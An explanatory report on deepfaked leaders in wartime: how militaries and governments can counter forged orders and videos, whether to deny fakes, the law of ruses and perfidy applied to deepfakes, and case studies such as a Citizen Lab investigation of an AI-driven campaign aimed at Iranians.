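| 4 | Brigade orders all three battalions to hold and puts a guard on the bridge | Other battalions may have had the call, and a new order cancels the false one |
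| 6 | A recording of the order plays on a local radio frequency. Brigade alerts the ministry by satellite phone | Civilians have now heard it too |
| 9 | The ministry cannot reach the minister. The general staff and the minister's private office both confirm that they know of no order | Two sets of records guard against a clerk's mistake |
| 12 | The named deputy releases a prepared denial, and state radio reads it out | Nobody has to draft it under pressure |
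| 15 | Liaison officers call allied headquarters, and the press office calls editors | Allies might otherwise halt a convoy bound for the bridge |
| 20 | Police with loudspeakers drive through the villages near the river | Many residents have no signal or power |
| 35 | The minister speaks live on radio and takes questions from a foreign reporter | An outsider can vouch for the minister |
| 60 | Brigade counts its units and finds that one platoon has crossed | A denial does not bring anyone back |

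The denial might read: "The army is holding the river. Ministers never give orders to troops by telephone or over public radio. Stay off the bridge road. Listen to this station at a quarter to nine." It starts with what is true, then tells people what to do and when they will hear more. It doesn't need to mention AI or explain how the recording was made.

The weakest point is minute 2. If the enemy is also jamming the brigade's radio, the officer can't verify the call, but he can't wait indefinitely either, because real withdrawals also happen when communications are failing. The plan should give him a time limit and a fallback, such as sending a runner to the next battalion. If that fails too, he has to decide from what he can see and hear. A breakthrough behind him should produce gunfire, wounded men or enemy vehicles on the road, so if there are none, that is evidence against the call.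 The right time limit depends on the ground, and no study gives a figure.

The citizens' part of the plan depends on the transmitters surviving. In a transcript published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang described an attack in which hackers took over an advertising billboard while false messages said that Taiwan's railway system had fallen. Tang said an invasion would require quite a different playbook, because if someone cut the undersea cables, even a large foreign press corps in Taiwan could not get its reports out. The foreign reporter's interview at minute 35 is therefore useful only if it can be sent abroad.

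| | Troops | Citizens | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tells them | Their own commander | Radio, police, local officials | A diplomat or officer they already know |
| What they need | A new order | What to do now | A statement of policy, with evidence |
| Deadline | Minutes | Before they set out | Before they respond |
| How they check | Code table or call back | A second public channel | Standing line, their own intelligence |
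| What may go wrong | They ignore the next real order | They block roads or ignore the next warning | They use the fake as a pretext |

Foreign governments are the hardest audience to persuade, but they usually allow the most time to do it. They give little weight to a bare denial of an invented insult or secret offer, as Qatar found in 2017. Qatar's experience suggests sending witnesses and records to undecided governments and putting less effort into those that wanted the quarrel anyway.

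### Afterwards

Within a few days of a faked message, the government should find out what people believed and did, since view counts don't measure either. It could use a short telephone or doorstep survey to ask people whether they heard the message, whether they thought it was real, what they did and whether they heard the denial. The army can check which units moved. Planners need this information to decide whether to spend more on warnings, on faster denials or on getting denials to more people.

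Publishing the evidence helps most with people who were undecided. It should include times, logs and independent witnesses, because readers can check these against other accounts. But SWP recommends varying detection methods and keeping some of them secret, since forgers can train their systems to evade any method they know. A ministry can publish evidence and still protect these methods by letting an outside laboratory examine the file and publish its conclusion without every detail.

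Trust will fall if the fake exposed a real failure, such as a hacked station or a slow reply. The ministry should then say what failed and what it has changed. This is a judgement, though after Hawaii's false missile alert people expressed mistrust of the authorities mainly once the correction had come slowly. The next genuine order matters more than any apology, because if it arrives by the route the leaflet promised, people have a reason to rely on that route again.

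### Should a government answer every fake?

NATO does not engage with most false stories, but debunks those that have spread widely and clearly harm the public, according to *Modeling the Impact of NATO Policy Actions on Taliban Disinformation Campaigns* (2025). Some intelligence professionals fear that replying to a falsehood gives it a platform and makes it seem legitimate. Taiwan's replies avoided calling a rumour vicious or harmful, because Tang believed that such a "slap in the face" would only entrench the people spreading it.

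Experiments give little support to the fear that denying a false claim makes people believe it. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, showed people fact-checks of false claims that they had probably never heard. Across three experiments with 1,718 participants, people who saw only the corrections did not hold stronger misconceptions than people who saw nothing. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, used news stories, including one in which a football club's chairman said that a player's absence was not due to a failed drug test. The denial did not make readers who were new to the claim more likely to blame a failed test, either immediately or a week later. In a third experiment, the researchers chose stories that would make people sceptical of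 the correction, and found mixed evidence that it could backfire. Denials from a wartime government that its audience already distrusts may carry the same risk.

These studies measure belief, so they leave open whether a denial draws attention to a clip or lets the enemy choose the subject. Krewson and Clarke think the second is the real problem, because a government that only replies never picks the topic or the moment. Their example is the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018. Russia put out dozens of conflicting stories. Britain released intelligence blaming Russia instead of answering each story, and almost 30 countries expelled more than 150 Russian diplomats and intelligence officers. After the murder of Alexander Litvinenko in London in 2006, Britain took nearly a decade to publish its evidence, and no such coalition formed.

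The comparison is suggestive, but relations with Russia were much worse in 2018, after its seizure of Crimea, so the expulsions may have had a lot to do with timing. Krewson and Clarke themselves call the evidence for influence operations thin. Salisbury was also a dispute about who had committed a crime, whereas a battalion that has just heard a false order to withdraw can't wait for its government to move the argument to more favorable terms. The closest equivalent to taking the initiative against a forged order is the notice in the leaflet, which tells people how to treat such an order before the enemy issues one.

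An enemy can also use a fake to provoke a damaging denial. Byman and colleagues recount that during the Cold War, American intelligence sent forged letters from the East German trade ministry to some of its foreign customers, saying that it could accept no more orders. The ministry did not know which customers had received the letters, so it had to write to all of them, which spread the embarrassment. Byman and colleagues suggest that a modern forger could plan a series of fakes in which each denial leads to a further "revelation". A government facing such a series might do better to deny it once and point people to a single page with the details.

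When a government decides whether to answer a fake, it should first ask whether anyone could soon do something irreversible because of it. If so, the government should answer at once, and only to the people who may have received it if they are few. It can leave most other fakes alone until they spread. This is a better first test than audience size. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *Building Resilience Against Information Threats*, RESIST 3's example matrices call for escalation when content poses a significant public risk and is likely to attract the media, while content with limited circulation may need only routine monitoring. That is sensible for rumours, but a cloned voice on the phone to one officer may be the most dangerous fake of the war.

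### Proof of life, and speed against certainty

When a leader is rumoured to be dead, silence leaves the question open, but each new video gives doubters more to inspect, as Netanyahu found. An appearance can also reveal where the leader is. The cautious course is to hold one unscripted meeting with people who don't work for the leader, such as foreign reporters or an ambassador, and delay publication until the leader has moved on. The office can then refer people to those witnesses and decline to argue about details in the videos, such as fingers or coffee cups. This advice rests on one well-documented case. Troops may not need proof of life if they already know who commands them when the leader is missing.

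The dispute over speed is about what to say before anyone is sure whether a message is fake. Byman and colleagues say that slowing down to verify is even more vital now, but they also warn that less careful analysts will comment in the meantime and lead more people to believe the fake. In the example of the 100 squads, about 22 more would leave if the government issued its denial after 30 minutes instead of 5. A wrong denial may be worse than a slow one, since it could keep troops in place when they should be retreating, and people would be less likely to believe the government's next denial.

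Officials can avoid much of the conflict between speed and accuracy by telling units what to do before judging whether a recording is fake. Within minutes, they can safely tell most units to "hold until your own commander confirms", whether the order is real or not. Any statement that the recording is fake can wait until they have checked the logs. RESIST 3 asks officials to attach high, medium or low confidence to their assessments, and Byman and colleagues suggest that journalists do something similar. This approach fails when even a short delay is deadly, and units in that position have to rely on authentication codes.

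### What governments have built and dismantled

Ukraine set up its Center for Strategic Communication and Information Security in 2021, a year before the full-scale invasion, so it was in place to issue the March 2022 warning. The center also advises civilians on how to act in war. Taiwan's officials drew on this advice, which includes not filming soldiers and not arguing with strangers, who may be provocateurs. Ukraine's arrangements are still unfinished. In September 2026 civil society groups were urging the government to adopt an information security strategy for the period to 2030, according to IMI's *Ukrainian NGOs urge state to adopt Information Security Strategy 2030* (2026).

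IORG's *Taiwan Counters FIMI* explains that Taiwan divides the work of countering foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) among ministries and local governments. This suits a one-hour response deadline, because a ministry knows at once whether its own minister gave an order. But dividing the work probably makes it harder to notice when fakes aimed at different ministries belong to one campaign.

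In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a National Centre for Information Defence "to detect, attribute and disrupt" hostile state disinformation, but gave few details (Martin, 2026, *Burnham announces plan for new UK center to fight disinformation*). Martin compares it with France's Viginum, founded in 2021, which acts only against foreign operations that use fake accounts, bots or similar coordination. Viginum does not judge whether particular claims are true, partly to avoid comparisons with Orwell's Ministry of Truth. An agency with that limit can warn a ministry that a fake is spreading, but the ministry must issue the denial itself.

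Central bodies are vulnerable to losing political support. Nina Jankowicz, who briefly headed a disinformation board at the US Department of Homeland Security in 2022, writes in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation* (Jankowicz, 2026) that the department "miserably failed", and asks whether the British centre can survive accusations of censorship. Other American units have since closed. A former State Department intelligence official told Defense One in 2026 that the structures protecting the domestic information environment no longer exist, naming the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, the Foreign Malign Influence Center under the director of national intelligence and several foreign aid programmes. The official added that analysts elsewhere in government now see little career benefit in raising the subject and that the country is "largely flying blind". The official may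 well have opposed the closures, but the closures themselves are on record. The military can still authenticate its own orders without these offices, so their loss mainly weakens early warning about fakes aimed at the public.

Having an office also doesn't guarantee that people can carry out the plan at three in the morning. SWP calls for tested procedures within the government, between departments and with EU and NATO partners, and wants Germany to adopt Taiwan's 60-minute rule. Taiwan says it checks its preparations through constant exercises, though Lin's presentation gives no results. In a small but useful exercise, an umpire could play a simulated order to a duty officer one night without notice, tell the ministry that its minister is unreachable, and time how long every unit takes to acknowledge the order to hold and how long the prepared denial takes to reach the studio.

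## Legal limits and the price of using faked leaders

A government that defends itself against faked leaders may also be tempted to make its own. If a cloned voice could send an enemy brigade the wrong way, the government's soldiers might not have to fight that brigade. The law of war allows more of this than many people expect, because it forbids only certain kinds of deception.

### Ruses and perfidy

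The central rule is Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It permits ruses of war, which are acts that mislead an enemy or induce him to act recklessly, and lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Price (2020) explains that any deception is lawful unless it is perfidious or breaks another specific rule, such as the one on improper use of enemy uniforms.

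The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, an online reference for lawyers, breaks perfidy into four elements. A deception is perfidious only if it has all of them:

- It concerns a protection that the law of war itself provides, such as the protection of people who surrender. A merely moral expectation does not count.
- It invites the enemy to believe that he is entitled to that protection, or that he must grant it to someone else.
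- The deceiver intends to betray that belief.
- Someone on the enemy side dies or suffers injury as a result or, on a wider view of the rule, falls into captivity.

The rule exists to keep certain signals trustworthy. A soldier who has seen men raise their hands and then open fire will be slower to spare the next man who surrenders.

### Five faked messages

An army that clones an enemy general's voice, orders a battalion to retreat and ambushes it on the road has used a lawful ruse, even if hundreds die. The soldiers obeyed out of military discipline, and the law of war gives nobody a right to genuine orders from their own side. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert group's account of how international law applies to cyber operations, lists bogus enemy orders as an example of a ruse, as Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian note in *Government Use of Deepfakes* (2024), a CSIS report. By the same reasoning,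 the false summons that may have drawn Iranian commanders into a bunker in June 2025 was lawful.

Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, argues instead that a deepfaked commander who sends troops to a place where the enemy kills or captures them could meet the criteria for perfidy. But perfidy requires that the troops were relying on a legal protection, and a superior's order is not one. Akkuş also considers a case in which one side's media falsely portray a village as nearly empty of men to lure enemy soldiers into an ambush, and concludes that this was probably a ruse. By the same reasoning, a false order also seems to be a ruse.

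A separate rule bans improper use of the enemy's flags, insignia and uniforms, and a deepfake video of a general would normally show him in uniform. Lawyers disagree about whether this rule covers only physical objects or also images on a screen, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 15*, which discusses a hacked tracking system. If it covers images, a faked video of a general might be unlawful even though a phone call using his cloned voice would not be.

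A faked offer to surrender that lures troops into fire is the clearest case of perfidy. *“Deepfakes” and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2020), by the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and a student co-author, describes a hypothetical version in which the victims' own chief of staff appears to announce that the attackers have agreed to surrender. The defenders stand down, and the attackers walk into the city and open fire. This is perfidy whichever leader is faked, because the defenders stood down to meet their legal duty to spare people who surrender.

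The fake Zelensky of March 2022 also talked about surrender, but he asked Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their own arms. If some had done so and the Russians had treated them properly as prisoners, they would have received the protection they expected, so the video would probably count as a ruse. Shooting them after they surrendered would have been a war crime even if no video had been involved.

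A faked ceasefire is harder to classify, because a soldier who thinks the fighting has paused has not surrendered and is not negotiating under a white flag. The U.S. Army's 1956 manual on land warfare nevertheless called it treacherous to broadcast a false claim to the enemy that the two sides had agreed to an armistice. The wording of the fake probably matters. "Hold your fire until noon" in a general's cloned voice is just another false order, but "Our governments have signed a ceasefire" is a claim about the legal relationship between the two sides, and shooting soldiers who relied on it looks much more like perfidy.

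The Tallinn Manual's example of perfidy is an email that invites the enemy to meet a representative of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in order to lead them into an ambush. A deepfaked video call from a Red Cross official would be the same offence if used in this way. Improper use of the Red Cross emblem or name is unlawful even if nobody gets hurt, although lawyers are less sure how far this rule applies online. In one of the Toolkit's scenarios, attackers hijack a Red Cross phone app and announce that aid workers will hand out supplies at a bridge. The crowd stops enemy reinforcements from crossing, and soldiers on the far side die. The Toolkit does not classify this as perfidy, since the attackers deceived civilians rather than the enemy, but says it arguably broke the rule on using the Red Cross's name.

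For the same reason, it is not perfidy to fake a president who tells civilians to flee along a road that the deceiver then bombs, but the bombing may still be unlawful. If the bombers aim at the refugees, they commit a war crime regardless of why the refugees were there. If they aim at a military convoy, they must weigh the expected civilian deaths against the military gain, and they can hardly call those deaths unforeseeable after sending the civilians there. Protocol I also requires constant care to spare civilians and forbids using their movements to impede military operations. The British broadcasts of 1945 that were meant to put German civilians in their own army's way long predate that rule and would be very hard to defend today.

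Existing law offers less protection to civilians who are misinformed by a fake but not attacked. *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations* proposes a ban on disinformation that affects civilians' ability to make informed decisions about their survival. A fake evacuation order would be an obvious candidate for such a ban.

### Where lawyers disagree

The ICRC says customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, prohibits capturing an enemy by perfidy. The United States says it prohibits only killing or wounding by perfidy. The statute of the International Criminal Court also criminalises only treacherous killing or wounding, according to the Case Matrix Network. In Operation Jaque, Colombian soldiers posed as aid workers and captured two guerrillas without killing anyone, which looks like perfidy on the ICRC's reading but not on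 the American one. Governments, human rights organisations and the ICRC itself largely accepted the operation, perhaps because it freed 15 hostages without a shot.

A deception that causes no death, injury or capture is not prohibited perfidy on either view, even if it destroys an ammunition depot. Corn argues in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* that the law should also punish attempts, to strengthen its deterrent effect. Under the present rule, fighters who feign surrender by video and then fail to hit anyone in their ambush escape the ban on perfidy, though they have damaged trust in surrender about as much as if they had succeeded. The separate ban on misusing a white flag might not apply if the video doesn't show one.

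The rule against perfidy also refers to an enemy's confidence and belief, which a computer doesn't have. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), White, Kwik and Velenczei imagine an attacker whose vehicles send false medical signals to make an automated weapon hold its fire. They argue that killing people this way is perfidy, because armies would otherwise have a reason to build weapons that ignore genuine medical signals.

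Protocol I binds only the states that have joined it. The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not, so it did not bind either side in the recent wars between Israel and Iran or between India and Pakistan. Russia and Ukraine have both joined. The ban on treacherous killing and wounding, which dates from the Hague rules of 1907, now binds every state, whether or not it has joined Protocol I.

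None of these rules covers a fake made in peacetime, such as the speech that hackers attributed to the emir of Qatar. Peacetime law bans coercive interference in another state's affairs, but lawyers don't agree on how to define coercion. The CSIS report concludes that a deepfake meant to discredit a hostile ruler after a disputed election might be lawful.

### Why a government might do it anyway

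The CSIS report draws on interviews with six people, including retired generals, a former head of an American intelligence agency and a former White House lawyer, who discussed five invented scenarios. All were uneasy about governments using deepfakes, but most saw exceptions.

The best argument for an exception is that a cheap fake may save lives. The report describes a scenario in which a ruler is planning genocide, and suggests that a deepfake shown only to his commanders might lead them to leave an area unguarded while the threatened people escape. The commanders would have to believe it for only a few hours, and few outsiders would think worse of the government that made the fake.

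Several interviewees also thought it fair to answer an enemy's deepfakes with deepfakes. A corporate leader proposed never using them first, but releasing a flood of them in reply. This seems likely to do more harm than good. A hundred deepfakes of Putin in March 2022 would have gained Ukraine very little, since Zelensky's denial had already worked, and they would have made it easier to dismiss real videos from Kyiv.

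A retired general from outside the United States defended deepfakes that show something true when no footage of it exists. The apparently AI-generated picture from the school strike in Minab shows the risk of this, because it gave people an excuse to deny real deaths. Clearly labelling such an image as a reconstruction would avoid most of the problem.

### The campaign aimed at Iranians

The best-documented recent case probably involves a democracy. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025), a report from Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, describes more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The accounts date from 2023, but 99.5% of their posts are from January 2025 or later.

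Between about 11:17 and 12:18 on 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, which holds many political prisoners. At 12:05 one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance. Israel's foreign minister reposted it, and several international news outlets republished it before BBC Persian identified it as fake. From 12:36 the accounts urged people to go to the prison and free the inmates, and told them the area was safe. Most of these posts had almost no views, though one had 46,000. The appeal failed, and security forces took control of the prison that afternoon.

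The accounts also passed off invented reports as the BBC's. In August they shared an AI-generated video in which three real Iranian singers call for revolution. All three live in Iran and have been in prison, and one had received a death sentence that was later overturned. The fabricated call for revolution could have sent the men back to prison. The video had 466 views on YouTube when Citizen Lab published its report.

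Fittarelli and colleagues think an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with it most likely ran the network, mainly because the operators seem to have known about the strike in advance. They cannot prove this, and consider an American agency the next most likely explanation. According to IBTimes UK's *Israeli-Linked Project Reportedly Using AI to Generate Fake Iranian Victims*, a separate investigation by the Israeli outlets Haaretz and TheMarker found an Israeli-funded campaign that used fake Persian-speaking accounts to promote Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah.

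The CSIS report proposes seven questions for officials considering a deepfake. The table applies them to the Evin campaign and to a hypothetical deepfake in which a general gives a false order to one enemy brigade.

| Question | False order to one brigade | Evin Prison campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Will it work? | Possibly, if the brigade can't check | It fooled newsrooms, but the appeal failed |
| Who will see it? | One headquarters | Anyone on X |
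| Could it harm civilians? | Little, unless the troops move into a town | It urged them toward a newly bombed prison |
| Is it lawful? | Yes, as a ruse | Not perfidy, but hard to square with constant care |
| Whom does it imitate? | A general | The BBC and three singers |
| What is it for? | An immediate military gain | Overthrowing a government |
| Could anyone trace it? | The enemy soon would | Researchers did, tentatively, within four months |

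The brigade order does better on nearly every question, mostly because so few people receive it. The former White House lawyer gave similar advice: if there would be "lots of eyeballs on a deepfake, don't go there."

### What it costs

A government that uses fakes weakens its own denials, which are its best defence against fakes of its own leader. As an invented example, suppose people think an accusation against a government is as likely to be true as false, and that the government always denies false accusations. If they believe it would deny only 1 in 10 true accusations, its denial makes the odds 10 to 1 that the accusation is false. If it has just admitted to a deepfake, and people now think it would deny half of all true accusations, its denial makes the odds only 2 to 1.

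Nobody has measured this loss. The CSIS report relies on expert judgement, and Britain's lies to the German high command did its reputation no obvious harm when the details came out after the war. But a public deepfake also reaches the deceiver's own citizens and allies, who may make decisions based on it. One retired American officer told the CSIS interviewers that nobody can control where such material goes. Even the private order could do damage if it became public, since other governments that learned how Washington had fooled Moscow might doubt genuine American intelligence.

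Enemies may also copy the practice, or use it to excuse what they already do. Another American military leader expected presidents to hesitate for this reason, since they worry about precedent more than their subordinates do.

Faked leaders probably do the most harm when they deliver the kinds of messages that help to end wars. If a government fakes its enemy's peace offer, that enemy has reason to treat the next real offer, from either side, as a trick. A sensible policy would therefore rule out faked ceasefires, surrenders and peace offers, including those that lawyers might defend as lawful ruses.

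### Who should decide

In a 2023 paper for Brookings, Byman and several co-authors suggested that the United States set up a review process for deepfakes, loosely modelled on similar processes in cybersecurity. As the CSIS report details it, an official of the National Security Council would chair a commission with members from the Pentagon, the State, Treasury and Justice departments, and the intelligence director's office. A civil society representative with a security clearance would speak for the public. The commission would start from a presumption against using deepfakes. The president would have to approve any exception, but could delegate this to the defense secretary during an ongoing war.

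The commission should assume the public will find out about a deepfake operation. *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (2024), by the same three authors, says the public usually does, because journalists investigate, detection improves and agencies leak successes they are proud of. A useful test is whether the operation would still be worth it if a newspaper described it a month later.

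No democracy seems to have publicly adopted such a process, or to have published rules in 2025 or 2026 on when it may fake a foreign leader, though armed forces may have secret rules. The U.S. Marine Corps' ban on misleading the American public does not settle whom planners may impersonate. U.S. Special Operations Command was reportedly considering deepfakes for its information operations by 2023. A commission might also have less power than its design suggests, since the former White House lawyer said the CIA alone would decide whether to use deepfakes in a covert action that a president had already approved.
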